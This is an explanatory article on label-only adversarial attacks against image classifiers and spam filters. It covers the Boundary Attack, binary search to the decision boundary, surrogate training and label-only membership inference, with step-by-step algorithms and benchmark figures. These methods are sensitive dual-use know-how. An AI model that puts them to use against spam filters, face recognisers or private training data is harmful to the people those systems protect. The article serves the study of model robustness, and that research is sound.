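# Adversarial attacks that see only the predicted class

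## What an attacker learns from a label

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a class such as "dog" or "bus", and a spam filter labels an email "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the classifier return a different class. The change is usually so small that a person would still put the input in its original class. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe a network that recognises a tiger cat in a photograph but returns "bus" when the pixel values are changed slightly.

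Research on adversarial inputs predates deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known cases to 1988 and the first work on fooling linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples for neural networks by following gradients. A gradient lists how fast a score changes as each coordinate of the input changes, so it gives the direction in which a small step changes the score most. Computing it requires the model's internal weights. In a label-only attack, also called a decision-based or hard-label attack, the attacker submits an input and sees only the predicted class, without gradients or scores.

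### Three levels of access

NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box when the attacker can do little more than submit inputs, called queries, and read the answers. A score-based attacker receives confidence scores for each query, while a label-only attacker receives only the predicted class.

A toy classifier shows how much these levels differ. Its inputs have two coordinates, a and b. It returns "blue" if 3a + 4b exceeds 10 and "red" otherwise. The attacker starts from (0, 0), which is red, and wants a nearby input that is blue.

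A white-box attacker reads the weights 3 and 4, sees that a step in the proportion 3 to 4 raises the sum fastest, and calculates how far to go without any queries. A score-based attacker has to measure the weights with queries instead. Moving a from 0 to 0.01 raises the sum by 0.03, and moving b by the same amount raises it by 0.04, which reveals the same proportion. A label-only attacker who makes these two moves gets "red" both times. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that a score varies smoothly with the input, while a label is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the class changes. Small test moves on the flat part therefore don't show the attacker which direction to go.

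How often real services return only a label is less clear than some papers suggest. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often do so. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey that sorts 164 attacks by what each assumes about the attacker, give the example of a face-recognition tool that answers only "match" or "mismatch". But they judge that most public prediction services return scores for a few of the most likely classes. A label-only attack works against both kinds of service, since an attacker can ignore the scores.

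An attacker can also look for an input that fools a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker owns and can inspect, and hope that it fools the target too. This takes few or no queries to the target. It does require a suitable surrogate and often data resembling the target's training data, neither of which a pure label-only attack needs.

### The attacker's task

An attacker may have either of two goals. In an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the classifier must return one particular class that the attacker chose beforehand, which is a much stricter demand when there are a thousand classes. For both goals Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduce the classifier's reply to a single quantity, the adversarial indicator φ. For a candidate input x′,

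φ(x′) = +1 if x′ achieves the attacker's goal, and φ(x′) = −1 otherwise.

The attacker can compute the indicator φ from the label alone. In an untargeted attack, φ is +1 whenever the label differs from the original one, and in a targeted attack, it is +1 only when the label is the chosen class. Each query therefore gives the attacker one bit of useful information. Brendel and colleagues point out that the approach works with almost any yes-or-no test for success, such as whether a speech recogniser's word error rate crosses some threshold, provided the attacker can find at least one input that satisfies the test.

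φ depends on a margin that the label-only attacker never sees. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class, and φ is +1 exactly when the margin is above zero. The inputs at which the margin equals zero form the decision boundary. In the toy example, the margin behaves like 3a + 4b − 10, and the boundary is the straight line 3a + 4b = 10. For an image classifier, the boundary is a curved surface in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. Labels change only where an input crosses this surface, so, as Xu and colleagues note, label-only attacks have to concentrate their search in a narrow region around it.

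Changing a label is trivial if the size of the change does not matter: replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and any good classifier will say "dog". The attacker's task is to change the label while staying close to the original input x. Written out,

minimise d(x′, x) subject to φ(x′) = +1,

where d measures distance. Many evaluations use a variant with a fixed limit. The attack then counts as a success if it finds an input with φ = +1 whose distance from x is within the limit, before it runs out of its query budget, and the attack success rate is the share of inputs for which it manages this.

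### How to measure a change

Two measures of distance are the most common. The ℓ2 size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single coordinate. A change of (1.2, 1.6) has an ℓ2 size of 2 and an ℓ∞ size of 1.6.

The best change depends on how its size is measured. In the toy example, the closest point on the boundary is (1.2, 1.6) under ℓ2 and about (1.43, 1.43) under ℓ∞. Moving both coordinates equally reduces the largest single change from 1.6 to 1.43, but increases the ℓ2 length from 2 to 2.02.

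An ℓ∞ size is easy to picture. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 means that no value changes by more than about 8 levels out of 255. An ℓ2 size is hard to interpret without knowing the number of coordinates. Dividing the size by the square root of that number gives the average change per coordinate (strictly, the root-mean-square change). A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 size of 1 is then a change of 0.0026 per coordinate, or two-thirds of one level, and an ℓ2 size of 10 is between 6 and 7 levels. A 32 × 32 colour image has only 3,072 coordinates, so the same ℓ2 size means a change seven times as large per coordinate. Chen and colleagues use this conversion when they describe an ℓ2 size of 0.559 on such images as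 less than 3 levels per pixel on average.

Papers measure perturbation size differently. Brendel and colleagues report the squared ℓ2 size divided by the number of coordinates, so one has to take the square root before comparing. A value of 0.000001 on their scale is an average change of 0.001 per coordinate, or an ℓ2 size of about 0.39 on a 224 × 224 image.

None of these numbers measures what a person sees. An ℓ2 size of 1 could be an invisible change spread over the whole picture or a single pixel value moved across its full range. The size limit is a proxy for the requirement that the true class stays the same, and Suya and colleagues find that this requirement is simply assumed to hold in the attacks they surveyed. The proxy is weaker when the limit is large. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, which some evaluations on large images use, lets every pixel value move by 51 levels.

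### Starting from a change that already works

White-box attacks typically start at the original input and move away from it until the label changes. A label-only attacker starting there cannot tell which way to move, because all the nearby inputs return the same label. Brendel and colleagues therefore reversed this procedure in the Boundary Attack, the first practical label-only method for large image classifiers. The attacker starts with an input that already has φ = +1, however far it is from the original, and moves it closer while checking that φ stays at +1. Whenever the attack stops, the attacker has an input that achieves the goal, and further queries only make the change smaller.

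A starting point for an untargeted attack is easy to find. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel at random and discard the result if the classifier still returns the original class. The new label only has to differ from the original one. It need not be a mistake, because random noise has no correct class. Chen and colleagues mix the original image with noise and increase the share of noise until the label changes, so the starting point keeps some of the original image.

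Noise is of little use for starting a targeted attack, since the model would have to assign it to one particular class. Attackers usually start from a real image of the target class. To make a classifier mistake a cat for a Dalmatian, an attacker takes a photograph of a Dalmatian and moves it towards the photograph of the cat. A targeted label-only attack therefore has a modest extra requirement of at least one input that the model already places in the target class.

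In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much that input helps. Their attack changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches for which values to raise and which to lower. They took the pattern of increases and decreases from either an image of the target class or an unrelated image, then moved along it and checked whether the classifier ever returned the target class. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, patterns from target-class images reached the target class in 10.1% of cases and patterns from unrelated images in 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the rates were 38.7% and 21.5%. Even with target-class images, the rates are well below 100% because the pattern keeps only the sign of each difference, so it does not lead exactly to the image it came from. A straight line from the original to that image cannot fail in this way because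 it ends there.

More target-class images help further. On ImageNet, with 5,000 queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, the attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded in 40.2% of trials with one such image and 77.4% with thirty. RayS, an earlier attack that uses no target-class image, succeeded in none of the 1,000 trials under the same conditions. The limit of 0.2 is loose, so these rates are better evidence of the value of a good starting image than of how well the finished images would pass unnoticed.

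### Finding the boundary by halving

Once the attacker has an input that succeeds, the quickest improvement is to move it straight towards the original until just before the label changes back, using binary search. The original has φ = −1 and the starting point has φ = +1, so the boundary must cross the line somewhere between them. The attacker queries the midpoint and uses it to replace the end with the same value of φ. Each query halves the interval and keeps the boundary inside it.

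Suppose the attacker of the toy classifier starts from (10, 0), where 3a + 4b = 30 and the label is blue. The interval has length 10. The attacker sees the table's φ column but not the column beside it.

| Query | Point | 3a + 4b (hidden) | φ | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | 15 | +1 | 0 and 5 |
| 2 | (2.5, 0) | 7.5 | −1 | 2.5 and 5 |
| 3 | (3.75, 0) | 11.25 | +1 | 2.5 and 3.75 |
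| 4 | (3.125, 0) | 9.38 | −1 | 3.125 and 3.75 |
| 5 | (3.438, 0) | 10.31 | +1 | 3.125 and 3.438 |
| 6 | (3.281, 0) | 9.84 | −1 | 3.281 and 3.438 |
| 7 | (3.359, 0) | 10.08 | +1 | 3.281 and 3.359 |
| 8 | (3.320, 0) | 9.96 | −1 | 3.320 and 3.359 |
| 9 | (3.340, 0) | 10.02 | +1 | 3.320 and 3.340 |
| 10 | (3.330, 0) | 9.99 | −1 | 3.330 and 3.340 |

Ten queries shrink the interval by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, from 10 to just under 0.01. The attacker keeps the successful end, (3.340, 0), because the other end is still red. In general, narrowing an interval of length L to a tolerance t takes log₂(L/t) queries, rounded up, so halving the tolerance adds only one query. Chen and colleagues tighten the tolerance as the number of coordinates d grows, and for ℓ2 attacks they stop when the interval is d^(−3/2) of its starting length. This takes 18 queries for a 32 × 32 colour image and 26 for a 224 × 224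 one, although the larger image has 49 times as many coordinates.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the attacker searches over a cap on how much each coordinate can differ from the original, instead of a position on a line. The attacker reduces any larger difference to the cap, then uses binary search to find the smallest cap that still succeeds along that path.

Binary search finds a boundary crossing, but not necessarily the nearest one. A curved boundary can cross the same line several times, so halving may skip a closer stretch where the attack would also have worked. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk at the start of their attack by moving outwards from the original in small equal steps until the label first changes, then halving only within the last step. This takes more queries but is more likely to find the first crossing, though it can still miss a region narrower than one step.

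### Distance depends on direction

The search in the table found how far the attacker must move from the original along one line before the attack succeeds. Cheng and colleagues call this the boundary distance, g(θ), where θ is the direction of the line. If a direction never leads to success, g(θ) is infinite.

In the toy example, the weights determine the distance to the boundary in each direction. Along (1, 0) only a grows, and 3a reaches 10 at a distance of 3.33. Along (0, 1) the distance is 10/4 = 2.5. Along (0.6, 0.8) each unit of distance adds 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 to the sum, so the boundary is 2 away. This is the shortest distance, because (0.6, 0.8) is the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and the gradient points the same way. Moving along (−1, 0) only lowers the sum, so the label never changes.

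The attacker who started from (10, 0) therefore ends up with a change two-thirds larger than necessary, and more halving along the same line will not help. With two coordinates, the attacker can try one direction per degree of the circle, at ten queries each, and find a direction very close to the best in 3,600 queries. Such a sweep is impossible with 150,528 coordinates, and a label-only attack uses almost all its queries to find a better direction.

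## Why hiding confidence scores was thought to protect a model

An operator can stop returning confidence scores without retraining the model or losing accuracy. For years, the known attacks gave little reason to doubt that attackers needed the scores, so hiding them looked like a defence with almost no downside. As late as 2017, Brendel and colleagues wrote that no effective label-only attack existed for deep networks trained on natural images.

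### The argument for protection

Most attacks express the goal as a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success, and follow its gradient. An attacker with scores can estimate the gradient from small test moves, a method known as finite differences. For a label-only attacker, who has only φ, the estimate along coordinate i is

(φ(x + h·eᵢ) − φ(x)) / h,

where h is the size of the move and eᵢ is a step of length 1 along that coordinate. This is exactly zero unless the small step happens to cross the decision boundary. If it does cross, the result is 2/h or −2/h, which depends on the attacker's choice of h and not on how steeply the margin rises. Cheng and colleagues conclude that only a combinatorial search remains, which they consider almost impossible in so many dimensions.

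Estimating a gradient by finite differences takes many queries even when the model returns confidence scores. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) count 536,406 queries for a single gradient of a 299 × 299 colour image, two for each pixel value.

Labels also carry little information. After n yes-or-no answers, an attacker can tell apart at most 2ⁿ cases. If an attack can raise or lower each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by a fixed amount, finding one particular pattern of changes takes at least 150,528 answers. A score with six reliable digits carries about 20 bits, so a score-based attacker could in principle need only a twentieth as many. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper on label-only attacks, describes gradient estimation from the top label as very inefficient.

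Without gradients, an attacker could pick a random direction and search along it for the boundary. Brendel and colleagues note that this produces changes orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. A flat boundary illustrates why. If the shortest path to it has length D, a path at an angle α to the boundary normal reaches it after D / cos α. In the toy example, a path 45 degrees off the normal is only 41% longer than the shortest one. But with d coordinates, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the normal, and cos α is typically about 1/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that makes the change about 388 times as large as necessary. Even if the attacker tries a million directions and keeps the best, the change is still about 80 times as large as necessary.

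These arguments are correct, but they don't rule out a better attack. φ is flat only away from the boundary, and binary search reaches the boundary in about 20 queries. The counting argument applies to an attacker who must find one exact pattern, but a great many changes may be small enough to be useful.

### Early query strategies for simple classifiers

A spammer can open an account behind a spam filter, send it test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied what such an attacker can learn about a linear classifier, which, like the toy classifier, compares a weighted sum of the input's coordinates with a threshold. They showed that the attacker can use labels alone to recover the weights, up to a common factor, to any desired precision.

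Their method needs one input from each class. The attacker changes the coordinates of one input, one at a time, to match the other. When the label changes, the coordinate just altered must have a non-zero weight, and a binary search along it finds a point on the boundary. In the toy example this point might be (3.33, 0). The attacker steps back by 1 to (2.33, 0), which is red, and measures how far each coordinate has to rise from there to make the label blue. The distance is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the weight of b is 1/0.75, or 4/3, times the weight of a. This is the same ratio that a white-box attacker reads from the model.

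Many spam filters record only whether each word is present, so the attacker cannot change a feature gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is then NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. In their alternative, the attacker starts with a legitimate email and brings it closer to the spam message. Each step removes one difference between the two, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the filter still lets the email through. If all word changes count equally, the final email differs from the spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes.

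They tried this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with an attacker who could alter words from lists of 1,000 or 23,000. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list. No attack needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the label, which made up 16.3% of runs for one filter and 27.6% for the other.

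Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended this work to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They also showed that the attacker does not need to reconstruct the boundary. Suppose the attacker wants to leave the convex region and measures a change by its ℓ1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The changes up to a given size form a diamond around the original input, with two corners per coordinate. If every corner lies inside the region, convexity guarantees that the whole diamond does, so the attacker needs a larger change. If a corner lies outside, changing the input to that corner is a successful attack of that size. Binary search on the size of the diamond then approximates the smallest successful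 change. In the toy example the diamond has four corners, and the search ends near (0, 2.5).

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on how the size of a change is measured. Nelson and colleagues show that, for ℓ2 size, finding a near-minimal change can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. This is the closest the early work comes to proving that revealing only labels protects a model, although it concerns the worst case and an attacker who insists on a nearly perfect result. The efficient methods had a more practical limitation, which is that the class regions of a deep network are generally not convex. Brendel and colleagues set these methods aside as specific to linear and convex-inducing classifiers.

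### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a surrogate model on labels the target predicted, then used white-box methods to compute adversarial examples on the surrogate. This avoided searching the target's decision boundary.

The attacker starts with a few representative inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, queries the target for their labels and trains the surrogate on them. For each image, the attacker then computes the surrogate's gradient for the label that the target returned, and makes a new image by moving every pixel value by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign. The surrogate's output changes quickly in that direction, so the target's label for the new image helps to correct the surrogate's boundary. The attacker queries the target for these labels,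 retrains the surrogate on the larger set and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried adding random noise as training points, but the surrogates failed to learn from it.

The researchers tested the attack on digit classifiers hosted by three companies, changing each pixel value by 0.3. The classifier at MetaMind, a service that returned only labels, misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was still 78.72%, even though the surrogate recognised only 67% of normal test digits. The attack can therefore succeed with an inaccurate surrogate. Classifiers at Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered images after only 800 queries. Once the surrogate is trained, an attacker can use it to produce any number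 of adversarial examples without querying the target again.

The targets were easier than the company names suggest. Papernot and colleagues had trained all three models themselves with the services' automated tools, using MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits. The changes to the images were also large, since a change of 0.3 moves a pixel value by more than 76 levels out of 255. Brendel and colleagues objected that the method works when images within a class vary little, as in MNIST, and that nobody had shown it to work on CIFAR or ImageNet. Papernot and colleagues fooled a traffic-sign classifier with 64% to 69% of their altered images, but this only partly answers the objection because every stop sign has the same design.

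Targeted attacks are even harder to carry out with surrogates. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 18% of targeted examples made on ImageNet-trained surrogates carried over to a commercial classifier. Later attacks use surrogates mainly to guide their queries to the target model.

### Turning labels into a score with noise

Ilyas and colleagues found a way to recover a kind of score from the labels. The attacker takes an input near the boundary, adds small random noise to it many times, and counts how often the copies still achieve the goal. The proxy score is

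S(x′) = the share of noisy copies x′ + δ for which φ(x′ + δ) = +1,

where the attacker draws each coordinate of δ uniformly between −μ and μ. Each label is still all or nothing, but the share rises smoothly as the input moves away from the boundary into the successful region.

Suppose the attacker of the toy classifier is at (3.4, 0), just inside the blue region, and adds noise of up to 0.1 to each coordinate. On average, 74% of the noisy copies are blue. Raising a by 0.01 increases the share to 77%, and raising b by 0.01 increases it to 78%. The ratio of these increases, 3 to 4, gives the direction of the boundary normal. At (0, 0) every copy would be red, so small changes to a or b would affect neither the proxy score nor the label.

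Measuring the share accurately takes many queries. With 50 noisy copies, the estimate is typically off by about 6 percentage points, twice the increase that the attacker needs to detect.

For a targeted attack, Ilyas and colleagues start with an image of the target class. They reduce the permitted ℓ∞ distance from the original image as far as they can without losing the target label, then follow the estimated gradient of the proxy score to move further into the target class, so that they can reduce the distance again. To estimate the gradient, they choose random directions u, compare the proxy scores at x′ + σu and x′ − σu for a small σ, and average the directions, weighted by the differences. This avoids measuring each pixel value separately. With 50 test points per gradient and 50 noisy copies per point, each estimate takes about 2,500 queries.

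They compared three levels of access to an ImageNet classifier, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.05, or about 13 levels.

| What the attacker sees | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Removing the last remaining probability multiplied the median number of queries by 54. A label-only attack would cost about $6,500 per image at the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial service, $2.40 per thousand queries, compared with less than $30 for an attacker who sees all the probabilities. Hiding the scores made the attack expensive, but it still succeeded on nine images out of ten. Much of the expense comes from this method's use of 50 queries for each value of the proxy score. The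 Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses no score.

### Hidden scores and the privacy of training data

Hiding confidence scores was also thought to protect the privacy of training data. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so early attacks used confidence scores, and a survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), lists returning only the label among the defences. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues used a label-only adversarial attack to measure how far each record lay from the decision boundary, and classed distant records as training data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this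 was correct for 88.0% of records, against 88.1% for an attack with scores and 83.5% for assuming that every correctly classified record came from the training data. On a set of shopping records, they tested MemGuard, a defence that distorts the scores but leaves the labels unchanged. It cut the accuracy of a score-based attack from 86.1% to 50.0%, which is no better than chance, while a label-only attack that used random noise stayed at 87.4%. The models had small training sets and overfitted heavily, which makes membership easier to detect. *OSLO* (2024) also notes that label-only attacks need many queries and identify few members when false alarms must be rare. Of the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested, only a strong penalty on large weights and differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training record, consistently reduced the leak. Both lowered the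 model's accuracy considerably, although starting from a model pre-trained on other data recovered most of the accuracy lost to differential privacy.

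## The Boundary Attack and its random walk

The Boundary Attack moves a successful input towards the original by trial and error. The attacker proposes a small random change and keeps it if φ is still +1. Over many repetitions, the input wanders along the decision boundary and ends up near the original. Label-only attacks still usually begin with a large change that succeeds, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending against score-based attacks.

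### One step of the walk

Let x be the original input, x′ the current successful input and D the ℓ2 distance between them. Brendel and colleagues build each step as follows:

1. Draw a random number for every coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0, and rescale the resulting vector to length δD, where δ is a small fraction.
2. Add this vector to x′, then project the result onto the sphere of radius D around x. The input has now moved sideways, without getting closer to the original or further from it.
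3. Move straight towards x by a fraction ε of the distance, which leaves a distance of (1 − ε)D.
4. Query the model. If φ = +1, the new point replaces x′. If φ = −1, discard it and start again from x′.

The attacker also clips every pixel value to its valid range.

In the toy example, suppose the attacker has reached (3.4, 0) and uses δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The sideways step is 0.34 long, and because the sphere is a circle here, the step can go up or down. If the noise points up, the attacker reaches (3.4, 0.34), and projecting this onto the circle gives (3.38, 0.34). The hidden sum 3a + 4b is 11.5, so the label is blue. The inward step leads to (3.04, 0.30), where the sum is 10.35 and the label is still blue. The attacker keeps this point, which cuts the distance from 3.4 to 3.06.

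If the noise points down, the sideways step ends at (3.38, −0.34). The sum there is 8.8 and the label is red, so the attacker goes back to (3.4, 0) and draws new noise.

The projection and the inward step matter more in high dimensions, where random noise is almost perpendicular to the line back to the original and so nearly always increases the distance. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) proves that noise alone brings the input closer with a probability of at most about 4D²/(σ²d²), where D is the current distance to the original, d is the number of coordinates and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each. An attacker who relied on noise alone would therefore need a number of tries that grows with the square of the number of coordinates.

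### Controlling the step sizes

The best δ and ε change during the attack, so Brendel and colleagues keep adjusting both. They sometimes query the sideways point by itself, before the inward step. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the possible sideways steps succeed, as in the toy example, where up succeeds and down fails. The attacker can therefore increase δ when the success rate is near 50%. If the rate is much lower, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, so the attacker reduces δ.

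The attacker adjusts ε in the same way, raising it when inward steps often succeed and lowering it when they rarely do. How large ε can be depends on the angle at which the boundary crosses the sphere. At (3.4, 0), a good sideways step allows an inward step of up to 13%. From a boundary point 10 degrees away from the best direction, the same sideways step allows at most 1.2%. At the closest point, (1.2, 1.6), the circle touches the boundary without crossing it, so both sideways steps end in red. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

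Foolbox is an open-source library that includes the Boundary Attack. Its documentation, *Decision-based attacks*, lists a starting value of 0.01 for both step sizes and an adaptation factor of 1.5.

### Results on image benchmarks

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with white-box attacks, using 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. One of the white-box attacks, DeepFool, treats the classifier as linear around the current input, steps to the nearest class boundary under that assumption, and repeats. Another, the Carlini–Wagner attack, refines the change to the image through many gradient steps from several starting points. The table gives the median squared ℓ2 size of the change divided by the number of coordinates, in millionths. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are networks trained on ImageNet.

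| Goal | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Untargeted | Carlini–Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| Targeted | Carlini–Wagner | 4,800 | 30 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 6,500 | 33 | 9.9 | – | – |

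In the untargeted tests, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than Carlini–Wagner on every network except the MNIST one, and smaller changes than DeepFool on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Taking square roots shrinks the differences further. On ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 size is about 0.12 for the Boundary Attack, 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for Carlini–Wagner. Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with its default settings, and tuning might have improved it. In the targeted tests, the target was the next class for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a random class for ImageNet. The Boundary Attack's changes in these tests were 5% to 32% longer than Carlini–Wagner's.

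An attacker who sees only the predicted class can get about as close to the original image as one with full access to the model. The attack also succeeded against networks trained to hide their gradients and against two commercial image recognisers.

The untargeted ImageNet changes are too small for an ordinary image file to represent. On ResNet-50 the average change is 0.08 of one level on a scale of 0 to 255, so saving the picture in whole levels would round most of it away. These figures measure how close the boundary is to an image when the model accepts fractional pixel values. An attacker who has to upload an ordinary file needs a somewhat larger change.

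Ten runs of the attack on one image converged to two different changes to the image, both similar in size, which suggests that the random starting point has little effect on the size of the final change.

### Why the walk is slow

The attack makes up for the missing gradients with many queries. Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image over 20 images on ResNet-50, and each forward pass is one query. Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 forward passes and 16,000 backward passes, which compute gradients, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

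The attack needs those 1.2 million queries to converge. Brendel and colleagues point out that it needs far fewer to produce a change that people would hardly notice. In their example of a cat that the model classifies as a Dalmatian, no trace of the dog remained after about 10,000 queries. That example seems to have been favourable. When Dong and colleagues ran the attack on 100 ImageNet images, the targeted changes to Inception-v3's inputs still averaged about 26 levels per pixel value after 10,000 queries.

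The attack needs many queries largely because images have many coordinates. Suppose the boundary is flat and the current direction is 45 degrees from the boundary normal. Nearly all of the random noise lies in directions that don't affect the label, so a sideways step of length δD typically moves the input only δD/√d towards the successful side. The sphere also curves back towards the original's side of the boundary, which moves the input back by δ²D/2. (In the toy example, this is the drop in a from 3.4 to 3.38.) A typical step is therefore useful only if δ is below about 2/√d, or 0.005 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Even with the best δ, it shortens the change by only about one part in 300,000. Including rejected steps, shortening the change by a tenth takes roughly 100,000 queries, even if the attacker always moves inward as far as the boundary allows.

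The attack also throws away much of what the attacker could learn. When the step down from (3.4, 0) fails in the toy example, the attacker could conclude that up is the better direction. The Boundary Attack uses the failure only to adjust its step sizes, and the next noise is just as likely to point down. Chen and colleagues say these discarded steps are one reason the attack is inefficient. Brendel and colleagues suggested learning a better distribution for the noise, or making it depend on which recent steps had succeeded.

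### Choosing the noise with knowledge about images

The Boundary Attack draws the noise for each pixel value independently from a normal distribution, although neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours. The Biased Boundary Attack, which Brunner and colleagues introduced in *Guessing Smart*, keeps the random walk but changes the noise in three ways.

The first change replaces independent noise with Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics in which nearby pixels change together. Brunner and colleagues expected such low-frequency patterns to fool classifiers more often, partly because many defences filter out fine-grained noise.

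The second change is a mask. The attacker multiplies the noise at each pixel by the current difference between x′ and x, then rescales the noise to its original length. This concentrates the noise where the two images differ, since the attacker would later have to undo any change made where they already match. But a mask can also exclude useful changes. At (3.4, 0) in the toy example, the difference in b is zero, so the attacker could never change b and would make no progress.

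The third change uses a surrogate model. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, removes the part that points towards or away from the original, and mixes the rest into the noise. More steps succeed if the surrogate resembles the target. Otherwise, the attack continues more slowly, using the remaining noise.

Brunner and colleagues tested all the combinations in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 images and a limit of 15,000 queries. An attack counted as successful if the ℓ2 size of the change was below 25.89, which is about 13 levels per pixel value on these 299 × 299 images.

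| Noise | Success rate after 15,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Independent | 33% |
| Surrogate gradient | 38% |
| Mask | 44% |
| Perlin | 57% |
| Perlin and mask | 80% |
| Perlin, mask and surrogate gradient | 85% |

Perlin noise and the mask account for most of the improvement. Adding the surrogate raised the final success rate by five percentage points but lowered the rate at 10,000 queries from 72% to 69%. The surrogate was weak, and attacks that relied on it alone succeeded on only 9% of the images. A better-matched surrogate can help much more. In the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used 64 × 64 images and allowed 1,000 queries per image, the median ℓ2 perturbation size against the five strongest models was 20.2 with independent noise, 15.1 with Perlin noise, and 9.5 with Perlin noise and surrogate gradients. This attack took second place in the targeted track.

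All of these versions, including the one with independent noise, use a different step-size rule from the original attack. Brunner and colleagues found that below 15,000 queries the success statistics were too noisy to be useful, and that using them to adjust the steps made the attack worse. They instead shorten both steps after each failure and restore the full lengths after a success. This works well early on but wastes queries after about the first 10,000. They also started each attack from the closest image of the target class in ImageNet's validation set, and an attacker with only a few images would have to start further away.

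### Learning the noise during the attack

The Evolutionary Attack by Dong and colleagues learns from the steps that succeed. It gives every coordinate its own variance, which determines how strongly the noise tends to change that coordinate. After each success, the attack updates a running average p of the successful noise vectors, and then the variance cᵢ of each coordinate i:

cᵢ ← 0.999 cᵢ + 0.001 pᵢ²

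The attack adds more noise to coordinates that changed consistently in earlier successful steps. Each step changes only one coordinate in twenty, chosen at random with a preference for those with high variance. The attack also draws the noise on a smaller grid and enlarges it to the size of the image, which reduces the search for a 112 × 112 face image from 37,632 coordinates to 6,075. It replaces the fixed ε with an inward pull, which it strengthens when more than a fifth of recent steps have succeeded and weakens when fewer have.

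Dong and colleagues report average squared changes on 100 ImageNet images. The table converts their results for Inception-v3 into levels per pixel value.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 51 | 34 | 17 | 1.1 |
| Untargeted | Evolutionary Attack | 19 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 49 | 38 | 26 | 3.4 |
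| Targeted | Evolutionary Attack | 30 | 13 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

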